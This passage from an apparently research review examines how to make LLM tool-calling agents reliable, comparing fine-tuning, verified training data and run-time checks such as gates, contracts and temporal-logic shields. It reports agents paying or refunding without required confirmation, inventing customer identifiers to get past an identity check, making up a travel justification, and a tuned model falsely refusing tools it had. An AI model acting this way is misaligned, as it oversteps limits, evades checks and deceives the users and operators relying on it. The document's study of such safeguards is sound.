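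When a model's training and test examples came from the same set, supervised fine-tuning gave the best result in 15 of the 18 combinations of model size and data. GRPO was best in two and the two-stage method in one. The 14-billion-parameter model achieved the highest score on xLAM, rising from 77.8% before training to 89.7%. The smallest model reached 85.6%, compared with 78.3% for an untrained model about fifty times its size. These results strongly support supervised fine-tuning for developers who have good examples of the calls their product will need.

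The results were much less reassuring when the training data came from elsewhere. The table shows accuracy on xLAM's test examples.

| Parameters | Untrained | Supervised on xLAM | Supervised on Glaive | GRPO on Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.0% | 85.6% | 45.5% | 70.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 68.1% | 87.2% | 43.5% | 72.8% |
| 4 billion | 76.6% | 88.0% | 68.4% | 79.2% |
| 8 billion | 75.3% | 87.7% | 74.4% | 77.7% |
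| 14 billion | 77.8% | 89.7% | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion | 78.3% | 88.7% | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Across the six sizes, supervised training on Glaive lowered the average on xLAM from 73.7% to 64.8%. Laskar and colleagues suspect that Glaive's narrow format caused the drop. None of Glaive's examples contains several calls at once, while more than half of xLAM's do, and 73% of Glaive's examples contain no call at all. The risk depends heavily on model size. The two smallest models accounted for most of the drop, losing more than 20 points each, while the largest gained slightly.

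GRPO on Glaive did no harm at any model size, but GRPO on ToolACE cut the 4-billion-parameter model's xLAM score from 76.6% to 41.4%, so reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent such losses. Where the training and test sets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 comparisons, and it beat supervised tuning by less than one point on average. Mixing the three data sets helped more. Models given supervised tuning on the mixture averaged 82.5% on xLAM and stayed within one to five points of the specialists on all three tests.

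All these scores are exact-match scores, so a model gets credit for an example only if it reproduces every call in the reference answer, although the scoring ignores capitalization and accepts a number written as text. The scoring doesn't execute the calls, so a different call that would have worked just as well counts as wrong, which may be one reason no model scored above 33.1% on ToolACE. An order for 300 mEq and an order with a harmless rewording in a comment field count as equally wrong. Every example in xLAM is also a single exchange, so a high score is little evidence that a model would respond sensibly to an error message or look something up before it acts.

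The same scoring supplied the reward for GRPO, with 0.2 for valid format, 0.3 for the right tool and up to 0.5 for the arguments. If the credit for arguments is proportional, the tenfold potassium overdose earns 0.9 out of 1, because four of its five arguments are right. Training would still discourage the overdose in a group with several correct orders, where its score would be below the average, but would reinforce it in a group of mostly malformed orders.

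### Success every time, and in other domains

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used critiques of individual actions to try to train agents that succeed every time. They had Qwen3-32B attempt each of τ-bench's 500 retail training tasks five times. Other models then labelled every action as valid or faulty and explained why, using the correct sequence of actions when available. Saeidi and colleagues trained a small critic on these labels. They ran the tasks again with the critic checking each action before it took effect, kept only the successful runs, and trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate them. For comparison, they trained other models on successful runs without critiques.

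Each cell in the table gives pass^1 and then pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed. Only the retail domain appeared in training.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 / 6.1 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 25.0 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 10.0 |
| 4B, successful runs only | 27.6 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.2 / 16.6 | 30.0 / 20.0 |
| 4B, critique-aware | 26.1 / 16.5 | 19.0 / 12.0 | 26.4 / 16.7 | 33.8 / 30.0 |
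| 8B, untrained | 14.1 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.9 / 5.6 | 32.5 / 20.0 |
| 8B, critique-aware | 30.0 / 14.8 | 9.5 / 6.0 | 30.6 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
| 8B, critique-aware, with critic at run time | 29.8 / 13.0 | 20.5 / 12.0 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 32.5 / 25.0 |

On retail tasks, critiques seem to have made the 4B model more consistent. It succeeded about as often as the model trained on successes alone, but its pass^4 was 16.5% instead of 12.2%. It also beat the best setup of Qwen3-32B, which supplied the training runs and scored 13.1%. However, the gain over training on successes alone is small, at about five of the 115 retail tasks, and an agent that reliably completes only one task in six is too unreliable for a shop to use.

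On airline tasks, the same training halved the 4B model's pass^4, from 24.0% to 12.0%. The untrained model's score may overstate its ability, since an agent that changes nothing can pass a task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. But the 8B model also got worse on these tasks, from a much lower starting score. On telecom and telehealth tasks, pass^4 rose for both sizes, but those domains have only 18 and 20 tasks, so one more success moves a score by five or six points.

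The last row of the table weakens the claim that training can replace run-time checks. The trained 8B model did best on airline and telecom when the critic kept checking its actions at run time, but the critic no longer helped on retail, the domain the model had trained on.

### Declining, asking and confirming

The idea of training a model to hold back dates from the early work on tool use. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, which first appeared in late 2024, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) thought that models invented calls partly because they had no alternative. They added two actions, switching tools and talking to the user. To teach these actions, they took existing examples and removed a needed value or swapped in unsuitable tools. They then trained the model to rank a correct call first, holding back second and an invented call last. They report a significant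 drop in invented calls.

Ordinary fine-tuning on tool calls can have the opposite effect. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of simulated office tasks and public tool-use data. They tested it on new office tasks, on the Berkeley leaderboard, and in a simulated online shop whose tools never appeared in training. The prompt stated the shop's rule that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before paying, cancelling or refunding anything. The last column shows how many times the agent broke this rule in 547 tasks.

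| Training data | Office tasks solved | Correct calls (Berkeley) | Declined when no tool fitted | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| First mixture | 99.4% | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Stock refusals removed | 99.2% | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Missing-tool examples added | 99.6% | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Near-miss examples added | 99.0% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

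The model trained on the first mixture looked perfect on office tasks, and in the shop it still used its tools and solved 79% of the tasks. But on the Berkeley leaderboard it answered 374 of 400 simple Python requests without calling a tool, usually claiming that it had no access to a tool described in its prompt. Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to about 780 examples from the public data, among 21,000 in total, that contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The model had learned from them to turn down many requests for a computation.

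Removing the refusals fixed the calls but made the model decline fewer unsuitable requests. The share it declined fell from 88.8% to 75.0%, and from 81.2% to 35.4% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Every remaining public example contained a call, so the model had learned to pick whichever tool came closest. For example, when a user asked for an external rate of return, the model called a tool that computes the internal rate.

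Kovalenko and Redchych then tried to teach declining directly. Examples in which the needed tool was missing made no difference on these requests. Near misses, in which the available tools matched the topic of the request but could not fulfil it, did help. With 1,500 of them, the model declined as often as it had before training. But in the shop it now paid or refunded 64 times without asking, compared with 7 for the untrained model. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model asked for confirmation less often because it had learned a sharper choice between calling a tool and declining.

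Training made the model safer on the tools it practised with. The untrained model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and a model trained on the first mixture took none. The model seems to have learned to get confirmation before using tools with those names, not before irreversible actions in general. Writing each tool's effect into its description, and giving some tools alternative names during training, reduced the number of unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop only from 24 to 19.

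No version of the model learned to ask which contact the user meant when two had the same first name. Every version guessed, because no training example had shown the model asking. Showing it bad actions to avoid did not help either. One method that contrasts good and bad actions cut the unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, but success there was 16.6 points lower than for a model that had continued ordinary training.

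These models are small, and most come from a single training run. Larger models may retain such habits better, as Laskar and colleagues' results suggest. But the practical danger doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a developer who tested only the office tasks would have seen 99% success in all four trained versions and no sign that they differed.

### Verification before deployment

Most of this training depends on checked data. Knorr and colleagues rewarded answers that matched a reference. Saeidi and colleagues kept only the runs in which τ-bench's database ended in the right state. Kovalenko and Redchych recorded their office examples by executing a plan for each task, and a program replayed agents' runs to check for broken rules. Collecting usable tools also takes testing. For *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) collected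 49,937 public web interfaces and kept 3,571 after live tests and weekly monitoring removed those that failed or returned unusable output. These tests check whether a tool responds, not whether a particular call to it is right.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, built a whole training programme on execution. For existing software, it works as follows:

1. An agent explores the system and achieves some result, such as a changed record.
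2. A model writes a user request for that result.
3. The system returns to its starting state, and an agent tries to fulfil the request.
4. A checker accepts the attempt only if it produces the recorded result.

Yuan and colleagues also generated simulated systems, each with programs that test whether a task is complete. The two methods produced 30,395 verified examples, which they used for supervised training. They then had the model attempt tasks in the simulated systems, restoring the same state several times to try different next steps. When one step led to success and another to failure, they used the pair as a training example of a better and a worse choice.

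The results are the best evidence for training. A model with 30 billion parameters rose from 52.4% to 85.1% on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench after supervised training, and to 88.2% after learning from 1,150 of these pairs. GPT-5.2, a far more general model, scored 89.9% on the same tests. The trained model's score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of varied tools, rose from 16.9% to 56.2%. Yuan and colleagues excluded the benchmarks' requests and data from training, so the gains extended beyond the training examples, whereas the gains from Saeidi and colleagues' retail training did not extend to airline tasks. The difference may be due to the breadth of Yuan and colleagues' examples, which included calls to tools under 2,260 different names.

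Verification's share of the gain is harder to determine. The same model, trained with the same settings on Toucan-1.5M, a much larger public data set, reached 77.7% on τ²-bench and 22.5% on MCP-Atlas. Yuan and colleagues' data is clearly better, but the two sets also differ in their tasks and tools. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the verified examples, so part of the gain is probably skill copied from it.

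### What an earlier check can and cannot do

Moving verification into training has two advantages. First, a wrong order in training harms nobody, and the developer can restore the system and try again. Second, the checker can use an answer key, which is often unavailable in live use, so some mistakes are much easier to catch. Saeidi and colleagues' annotators could see the correct sequence of actions, and Yuan and colleagues' checker had the expected final state.

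The main drawback is that nobody checks the calls the model makes in actual use. A model that scores 88.2% fails about one task in eight, and its failures have the same valid format as its successes. The verified examples show only that similar calls were right on other occasions, so the hospital can't use them to tell whether a potassium order on its way to the pharmacy is wrong.

Rules also change. If a hospital lowers its threshold for replacing potassium, an engineer can change one number in a program that checks orders, but a model trained on many examples of the old rule may keep following that rule until someone retrains it. The hospital can put the new threshold in the prompt, but the model may not follow it reliably. In the shop experiment, the tuned models broke a rule in their prompt more often than the untrained model did. Retraining is also risky, since each change to Kovalenko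 and Redchych's data fixed one behaviour and disturbed another.

Mistakes are also harder to diagnose in a trained model than in a program. When a program lets a bad order through, an engineer can read and correct the rule responsible, but a trained model has no such rule to inspect, so the developer can only add examples and test again.

Some checks that developers build for training need no answer key and could also run on live calls. Kovalenko and Redchych's replay program checks a log of calls against three such rules: the model must get confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat a write that would create a duplicate, and must read a record before changing it. Besides the log, the program needs only a short declaration of what each tool does, such as whether it deletes data or moves money. With the same declarations, the software around the model could stop an unconfirmed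 refund before it went through.

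## The case for rules that check each call before it runs

A program that checks each call against a written rule before the tool runs gives the same verdict whenever the call and the data are the same, regardless of the model's prompt or training or how persuasive the user was. If a model follows a dosing rule in 99% of runs, the wrong orders it places in the other 1% look like the rest, but a program that recomputes the dose catches them. Running the model again is a poor substitute, as Reddy and colleagues point out, because the operator has no reason to retry after a silent failure.

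A written rule also has practical advantages over behavior trained into a model. A pharmacist can read it and object to it, and an engineer can change a threshold on the day the policy changes. The rule also takes almost no compute to run because it adds no model calls.

### A gate for the potassium order

The simplest version is a gate, which Reddy and colleagues define as a function of the proposed call and the current data:

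$$g(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{data}) \to \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

A gate reads data without changing it and doesn't use a language model. It has no answer key, only records that the agent could have looked up itself. If it rejects a call, the harness skips the tool and gives the model a short reason in place of the tool's result, so that the model can try something else. Multiple gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection counts.

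A gate for the potassium order takes a few lines. The 24-hour limit is invented for the example.

```
gate(tool, args, records):
    if tool is not "medicationrequest.create": allow
    if args.drug_code is not ORAL_POTASSIUM:   allow

    lab = latest potassium result for args.patient
    if lab is missing or older than 24 hours:
        reject "Retrieve a current potassium level first."
    if lab.value >= 3.5:
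        reject "The level is not low, so no replacement is due."

    right_dose = 10 * round((3.5 - lab.value) / 0.1)
    if args.unit is not "mEq" or args.dose is not right_dose:
        reject "The dosing rule gives {right_dose} mEq."
    allow
```

For a level of 3.2, the gate computes a dose of 30 mEq and rejects orders for 300 or 40 mEq. It also stops an order for a patient whose level is 4.1 or who has no recent result.

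The gate guarantees only that no order that breaks this rule can go through this tool, provided that the rule is right, the lab result is accurate, every order passes through the gate, and the record doesn't change between the check and the write. It would still allow the right dose for the wrong patient if that patient's level was also 3.2. It would also allow a second copy of the same order after a lost response, because the patient's lab result would not have changed yet. Adding a check for a recent potassium order would stop the duplicate. But if the clinician only wanted a repeat test, no rule based on the record can catch the mistaken order.

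### Four gates in a simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were silent. They wrote four gates from the airline's policy, which block cancellations that the policy forbids, check changes to baggage, block any change to the number of passengers, and block writes to any record that the agent has not read in the current session. They ran every task five times with the gates and five times without, in otherwise identical software, and scored each run by the benchmark's usual check of the final database.

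| Model and tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| gpt-5.2, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| gpt-5.2, 18 tasks where a gate fired | 33.3% | 66.7% |
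| gpt-5.2, 32 tasks where none fired | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The gain of about 12 points for gpt-4o-mini is unlikely to be luck, because the larger repeat found almost the same gain. In the first experiment, 25 of the 31 additional successes were on tasks where a gate had fired, as expected if the gates caused the gain. The small rise on the other tasks is within the range of chance. The agent also became more consistent, as its chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task rose from 8% to 26%.

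One task shows the advantage of checking the record. A customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking itself, not the customer's account of it. With gates, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 handled this task correctly in all 16 runs. Without them, no configuration succeeded in more than one run in 16. Reddy and colleagues argue that better prompting could not have helped, because the model already had the rule but was wrong about the facts. That seems too strong, since a prompt could tell the model to trust the record over the customer, and they did not test one that did.

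The results for gpt-5.2 are less certain, because nobody has repeated this part of the experiment and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Although gpt-5.2 is a far stronger model, a gate fired in 43 of its 250 runs, so it still attempted forbidden writes.

Even with gates, gpt-4o-mini failed 145 of 250 runs. The gates removed about one failure in six, although more than three quarters of the failures had been silent. Many wrong final states must therefore have come from mistakes that didn't break these four rules, such as choosing the wrong flight, or from an agent that couldn't find a permitted way to finish. On one task, a gate repeatedly rejected the agent's call, and the agent failed all five runs because it never found another plan.

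The study does not show how much of the gain came from blocking calls and how much came from the reason given with each rejection, which is useful advice for the model. Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that rejects calls without explanation, or a prompt that repeats the four rules more forcefully. This distinction matters little to an operator who only wants to know whether to install gates, since the reason comes with the gate. The researchers also wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks.

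### When the gate is wrong

Reddy and colleagues counted each rejection as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, which they tried but left out of the final four. The last column shows how average success changed when they removed a gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Times fired | Times right | Precision | Change when removed |
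|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the agent should have made and only two that it shouldn't. Researchers studying this problem wrote the gate, a short program, from a published policy, yet 95% of its blocks were wrong. In *VReAct*, a pilot study of checks on agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) note that deterministic checks give repeatable results but not necessarily correct ones. A hospital that entered an old threshold in its potassium gate, for example, would reject correct orders just as reliably.

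Repeatability does make such errors easier to find. The 40 wrong rejections are all in a log and come from one rule that an engineer can read and repair. A hospital could also run a new gate for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and have a pharmacist review the orders it would have stopped.

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The precision figures fit this view, but the removal test supports it only weakly. If that gate produced nearly all of the 12-point gain, removing it should lower success by much more than the 2 points observed. The passenger gate was never wrong, yet success rose by 4 points without it. Differences this small may be mostly noise, so the table is better evidence about which gates made mistakes than about which ones helped.

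A gate that helps one model can hinder another. On three tasks, gpt-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them, and a gate fired on all three. The suite had been chosen based on its results with gpt-4o-mini.

### Rules inside the tool

If gates work by stopping writes that a tool would wrongly accept, they should do little where the tool already rejects such writes. Reddy and colleagues tested this twice, first on eight tasks from the benchmark's shop, whose tools enforce many of the rules themselves. With gates, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference well within chance. Most of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the shop's own software would have accepted.

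The second test used 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The gate never fired, and success barely changed (52.5% without it and 51.0% with it). This test is weaker evidence because the gate only checked whether the function in the call existed. Still, wrong calls in these tasks usually return an error, so any gate would have few silent breaches to catch.

These results suggest that the best place for a rule is often the tool itself. If the hospital's ordering software rejects any potassium dose that doesn't match the latest lab result, the rule applies to every agent and every clinician who types an order by hand, and none of them can bypass it. The software can also check the record and save the order in a single step, so the record can't change between the two. A gate in front of that software would repeat the check and might get it wrong, as the shop's gate did.

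Some rules are better kept outside the tool. A hospital may buy its ordering software from a company that won't change it, or may want stricter limits for a model than for a doctor. Other rules depend on what happened earlier in the session, such as whether the customer confirmed a refund, and the tool can't check these because it receives only the call.

The controls also limit how far the positive result can be generalized. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, checkable rules and tasks likely to lead an agent to break them, and found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, but only one of the five gates they tried there fired. On eight airline tasks chosen because they were likely to produce breaches, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. The benefit to an operator is therefore likely to depend on how often its agent attempts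 forbidden writes and how often its tools accept them, both of which are easy to count from logs.

### Failing open and failing closed

A gate can crash, or the database it reads may be unavailable. Its designer has to decide in advance whether the call then goes through (failing open) or is blocked (failing closed).

Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open and recorded each error, so that bugs in the gates would not block good calls. This is sensible for airline bookings, which somebody can usually restore. But it weakens the guarantee, because a forbidden call goes through whenever the gate breaks. It can also hide bugs, because a gate that crashes on every call rejects nothing, just like a working gate that receives only permitted calls.

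For the potassium order, failing open means an unchecked dose goes to the pharmacy whenever the lab database is down. Failing closed is also risky, because very low potassium is dangerous and the patient may be waiting for the drug. The hospital can reduce that risk by sending blocked orders to a pharmacist. It can also choose differently for each tool. A gate on a tool that only reads records can fail open with little risk, but a gate on an irreversible action should fail closed.

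The pseudocode above has an explicit rule that rejects an order when the lab result is missing. A carelessly written gate might instead crash when it finds no result, and if it fails open, the order would go through even though nobody has checked the patient's potassium.

### Contracts on both sides of the call

A gate runs only before the call. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, add a check on what comes back. They borrow from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about whether programs are correct, and give each tool $t$ a contract:

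$$\{P_t\}\ t\ \{Q_t\}.$$

The precondition $P_t$ must be true before the tool may run. The postcondition $Q_t$ must be true of the result before the system accepts it. Between calls, the system keeps a list of facts that it treats as established, each with a name, a value and a type, and only a result that passes its postcondition can add to the list. At each step the system works as follows:

1. The model says what it needs, and a search finds up to ten suitable tools.
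2. The system drops any tool whose precondition is false, given the established facts.
3. The model fills in the arguments and the tool runs.
4. If the result meets the postcondition, the system adds it to the facts. Otherwise it discards the result and tries the next tool.

For potassium, a precondition could require that the facts include a recent lab result for this patient. A postcondition on the lab lookup could require a number, a unit and a date, so that an empty reply never counts as a result. A similar check would have helped Chethan's factory agent, which treated an empty reply as meaning that a station had no defects.

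Liu and colleagues tested the system on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services for navigation, code repositories and financial analysis. The table gives the average success across those three areas.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Postconditions only | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Preconditions only | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Both | 57.0% | 38.0% |
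| Best rival method | 51.5% | 34.2% |

Checking results helped more than checking whether a tool could run. The contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls in this benchmark. The most common reason for rejecting a call after it ran was an empty result that the service had reported as a success (6.3% of calls). The lead over the best rival is modest, at two tasks out of 40 for GPT-5.2 in financial analysis.

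These contracts protect a medical order less than the word "contract" suggests. As Liu and colleagues define it, a precondition depends only on the established facts, and the system checks it before the model has filled in the arguments, so it cannot distinguish a dose of 30 from one of 300. They also report that preconditions caught invented values in 8.4% of calls, which their published procedure doesn't explain. The paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way of evaluating when models should refuse to use a tool, but the rest of the paper describes a different project, so the paper's figures need independent confirmation.

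Postconditions have a more basic limit, because they run after the tool has acted. Discarding the result is enough to correct a bad search, but it doesn't cancel a drug order. If the system then tries the next suitable tool, it may order the drug again. The published examples also show that a contract can be too strict. A weather service returned the temperature and conditions in New York, which was all the user had asked for, but the system discarded the answer because it had no humidity reading. This led to one extra lookup, but a system that rejected a pharmacy's reply for a similar reason could order a second dose.

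### Rules about the order of calls

Neither a gate nor a contract can detect a call that the agent never makes. If an agent finds a low potassium level, orders nothing and reports success, there is no call for a gate to reject. Catching the omission requires rules about the whole sequence of actions.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Two rules for patient $p$ might be:

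$$\neg\,\text{order}(p)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{checked}(p)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{low}(p) \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{ordered}(p)\big)$$

The first rule forbids a potassium order until the patient's level has been checked. $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so if the check never happens, the order stays forbidden. The $p$ prevents a check on one patient from permitting an order for another. In the second rule, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so whenever a level is low, a confirmed order must follow before the session ends, and the agent's claim to have placed one does not count.

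MENTOR turns these formulas into a map of every situation the task can reach, treating the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the outside system chooses results. It uses this map to block calls that would break a rule now or make a breach unavoidable later, and to suggest a call that would bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. For the values inside a call, it uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. A system like this could block the order for 300 mEq and propose the same order with 30 mEq.

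In a typical test, a user asks for a business-class flight without giving the urgent reason that the travel manual requires. Unshielded agents often made one up. MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the same flight in economy.

Anand and colleagues tested two small commercial models on four sets of tasks. The table gives pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
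|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

All eight scores rose, although each has a standard error of 5 to 8 points and the smallest gains could be due to chance. Much of the benefit was greater consistency. On airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of single runs with or without MENTOR, but with MENTOR it more often succeeded in all five of five runs. The same researchers built this benchmark, so results on AgentOrca, which others built, are a useful check. On AgentOrca's healthcare tasks, the open-weight Qwen3-8B rose from 23% to 92%, and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 87% to 92%.

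The scorer for SOP-Bench, a benchmark of workplace procedures, does not check the arguments of calls. On the patient-intake tasks, in 68% of the runs scored as successes for Qwen3 without a shield, the agent had registered a patient with details that did not match those it had just looked up. With MENTOR, no successful run contained this mistake, because one of MENTOR's rules compares the details being registered with those looked up.

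These guarantees apply to the formulas, which may not match the manual. One language model translates the manual into formulas, a second writes test cases, and the first revises its formulas until they agree with the test cases or time runs out. Agreement is some evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove it. MENTOR's travel manual bans flights on short routes, and its formula forbids every later flight on a route once a check has shown the distance to be under 500 km. A route's length doesn't change, so the result of that check stays valid. But if someone copied that pattern for potassium orders, a single normal result would forbid every later order in the session, even after the patient's level had fallen.

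The results depend heavily on the quality of the translation. On the operations tasks, Qwen3's chance of succeeding in all three runs was 64% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas and 34% when Claude Sonnet did. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider translation the weakest point of the approach. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o produced valid planning code 96.1% of the time but correct code only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but if any model writes a wrong formula, the checker will approve wrong actions just as it approves right ones.

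MENTOR also needs a language model while it runs, to turn the user's request and any free-text results into facts that the rules can use. On one set of tasks, replacing gpt-4.1 with an untuned open-weight model for this step cut the chance of three successes in a row from 80% to 7% or less. A small model trained for it did nearly as well as gpt-4.1-mini. The verdicts can therefore vary if the extracted facts do, so a hospital would do better to take the potassium level from a numeric field than from a model's reading of a note. Anand and colleagues say their system doesn't suit tasks where the agent has to talk with a person, which rules out much of customer service and some clinical work.

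### What the agent does after a rejection

Stopping a bad call leaves the task unfinished. In the business-class example, AgentSpec, a system that enforces hand-written rules without suggesting alternatives, blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent then booked nothing. On the airline tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in 46% of single runs on its own, 51% with AgentSpec and 75% with MENTOR, so the advice seems to have helped more than the blocking. For Qwen3.6 on the operations tasks, however, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR, with 84% against 79%.

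The most serious evidence against run-time rules comes from a τ-bench study described by Dantas and colleagues. Checks stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. Blocked agents looked for other ways through, and some invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. They stress that it comes from a single study, and they grade the certainty of this claim as low, as they do for most of the field's main claims.

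The airline gates raised success instead. One likely reason is that a forbidden cancellation fails the task anyway, so blocking it loses nothing and gives the agent another chance. Whether the agent can use that chance depends on the model, the advice it gets, and whether there is a permitted way to finish. Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the model write a permitted call in place of the forbidden one. With it, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results suggest that checking calls need not reduce task success in some settings, but an operator cannot assume that a high blocking rate means much work gets done safely.

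An agent that stops and says why is still useful, because a person can take over. Afoud and Wu tested this with a small model of 8 billion parameters, which had to answer questions by linking four facts from a set of paragraphs. Without checks, the agent never produced an answer. It kept searching until it reached a step limit or, with the limit removed, until the model's host refused further requests. With simple checks on its answers, it answered four of five questions correctly and declined the fifth, with identical results when each question was asked a second time.

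The pilot cannot show that the checks made the difference. The checked version also refused to repeat an identical search, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone may have broken the loop. Their clearest finding is that a wrong answer can pass simple rules. In one run with a planner, the agent named the wrong navigator at its second step. The answer was present, had the right type and appeared in the source text, so it passed every check, and the later steps built on the error.

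For the potassium order, a hospital could let the agent correct a rejected call once or twice, then send the case to a pharmacist with the reason for the rejection. Without this limit, the agent might keep trying until it finds a call that no rule covers, such as an order for a different potassium product whose code is missing from the gate.

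## Checking against the real system: solvers, simulators and read-back

A gate that rejects bad potassium orders before they run still cannot confirm that a good order reached the patient's record. Some calls also depend on numbers that no record contains, such as the voltages in a power grid after a line fails. Execution grounding addresses both problems. A solver can compute the numbers, a simulator can test the action beforehand, and software can read the record back after a write to check what it now contains.

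### Numbers that only a solver may supply

Grid engineers routinely do power-flow analysis. Given what the generators supply and the customers use, they work out the voltage at every junction of the grid (a "bus") and the power in every line. At each bus $i$, the active power must satisfy

$$P_i = V_i \sum_{j} V_j\big(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big),$$

where $V$ is the size of the voltage, $\theta$ is its angle, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power. Each bus's voltage also appears in its neighbours' equations, so nobody can solve them one at a time. The standard method, Newton-Raphson, starts from a guess, measures how far each equation is from balancing, adjusts all the voltages together, and repeats until the error is negligible.

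A language model that answers directly can write plausible voltages without doing any of this. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on four standard test grids. They randomly changed the loads and generator settings 40 times per grid so that the models could not simply recall published solutions. The table gives the average error in the power on each line, in megawatts.

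| Model | 14 buses | 30 buses | 57 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no solver | 5.23 | 10.93 | 31.10 | 67.83 |
| GPT-5.4, no solver | 2.29 | 7.29 | 31.84 | 53.66 |
| GPT-5.5, no solver | 3.13 | 6.43 | 40.64 | 98.79 |
| Any of the three, with a solver | 0.003 or less | 0.003 or less | 0.003 or less | 0.003 or less |

Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a solver can be expected to get the solver's answers. The more useful finding is that the models called the right tools and copied the results correctly. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same when they scheduled electric-car charging for 20 days at a site with a 50 kW limit. With a solver, both matched its schedules on every measure. Without one, GPT-4o left an average of 209 kWh of requested energy undelivered per day and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 265 kWh, compared with 28 kWh for the solver. GPT-4o's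 schedules also peaked at 77 kW on average. Scheduling each day with the solver took about 30 seconds, mostly because of the language model, since the solver alone needs less than a second.

Rojas and colleagues turn this division of labour into a rule, which they call solver-grounded design. A system may report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passes an explicit check. The model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result, but never computes a physical quantity itself. The checks are of two kinds. One tests whether the result obeys the physical and operating limits. The other compares each number $r_k$ in the model's report with the tool's value $z_k$, and requires

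$$|r_k - z_k| \le \epsilon_k,$$

where the tolerance $\epsilon_k$ might be 1% for the power on a line. If any check fails, the system has to report the failure and its cause instead of a number. Rojas and colleagues call this safe failure.

This rule takes little computation to apply because checking a power-flow solution is much easier than finding one. A program only has to substitute the voltages into the equations and check whether they balance. GPT-5.5's unaided answers for the largest grid were out of balance by an average of 83 MW per bus, which this check would have caught.

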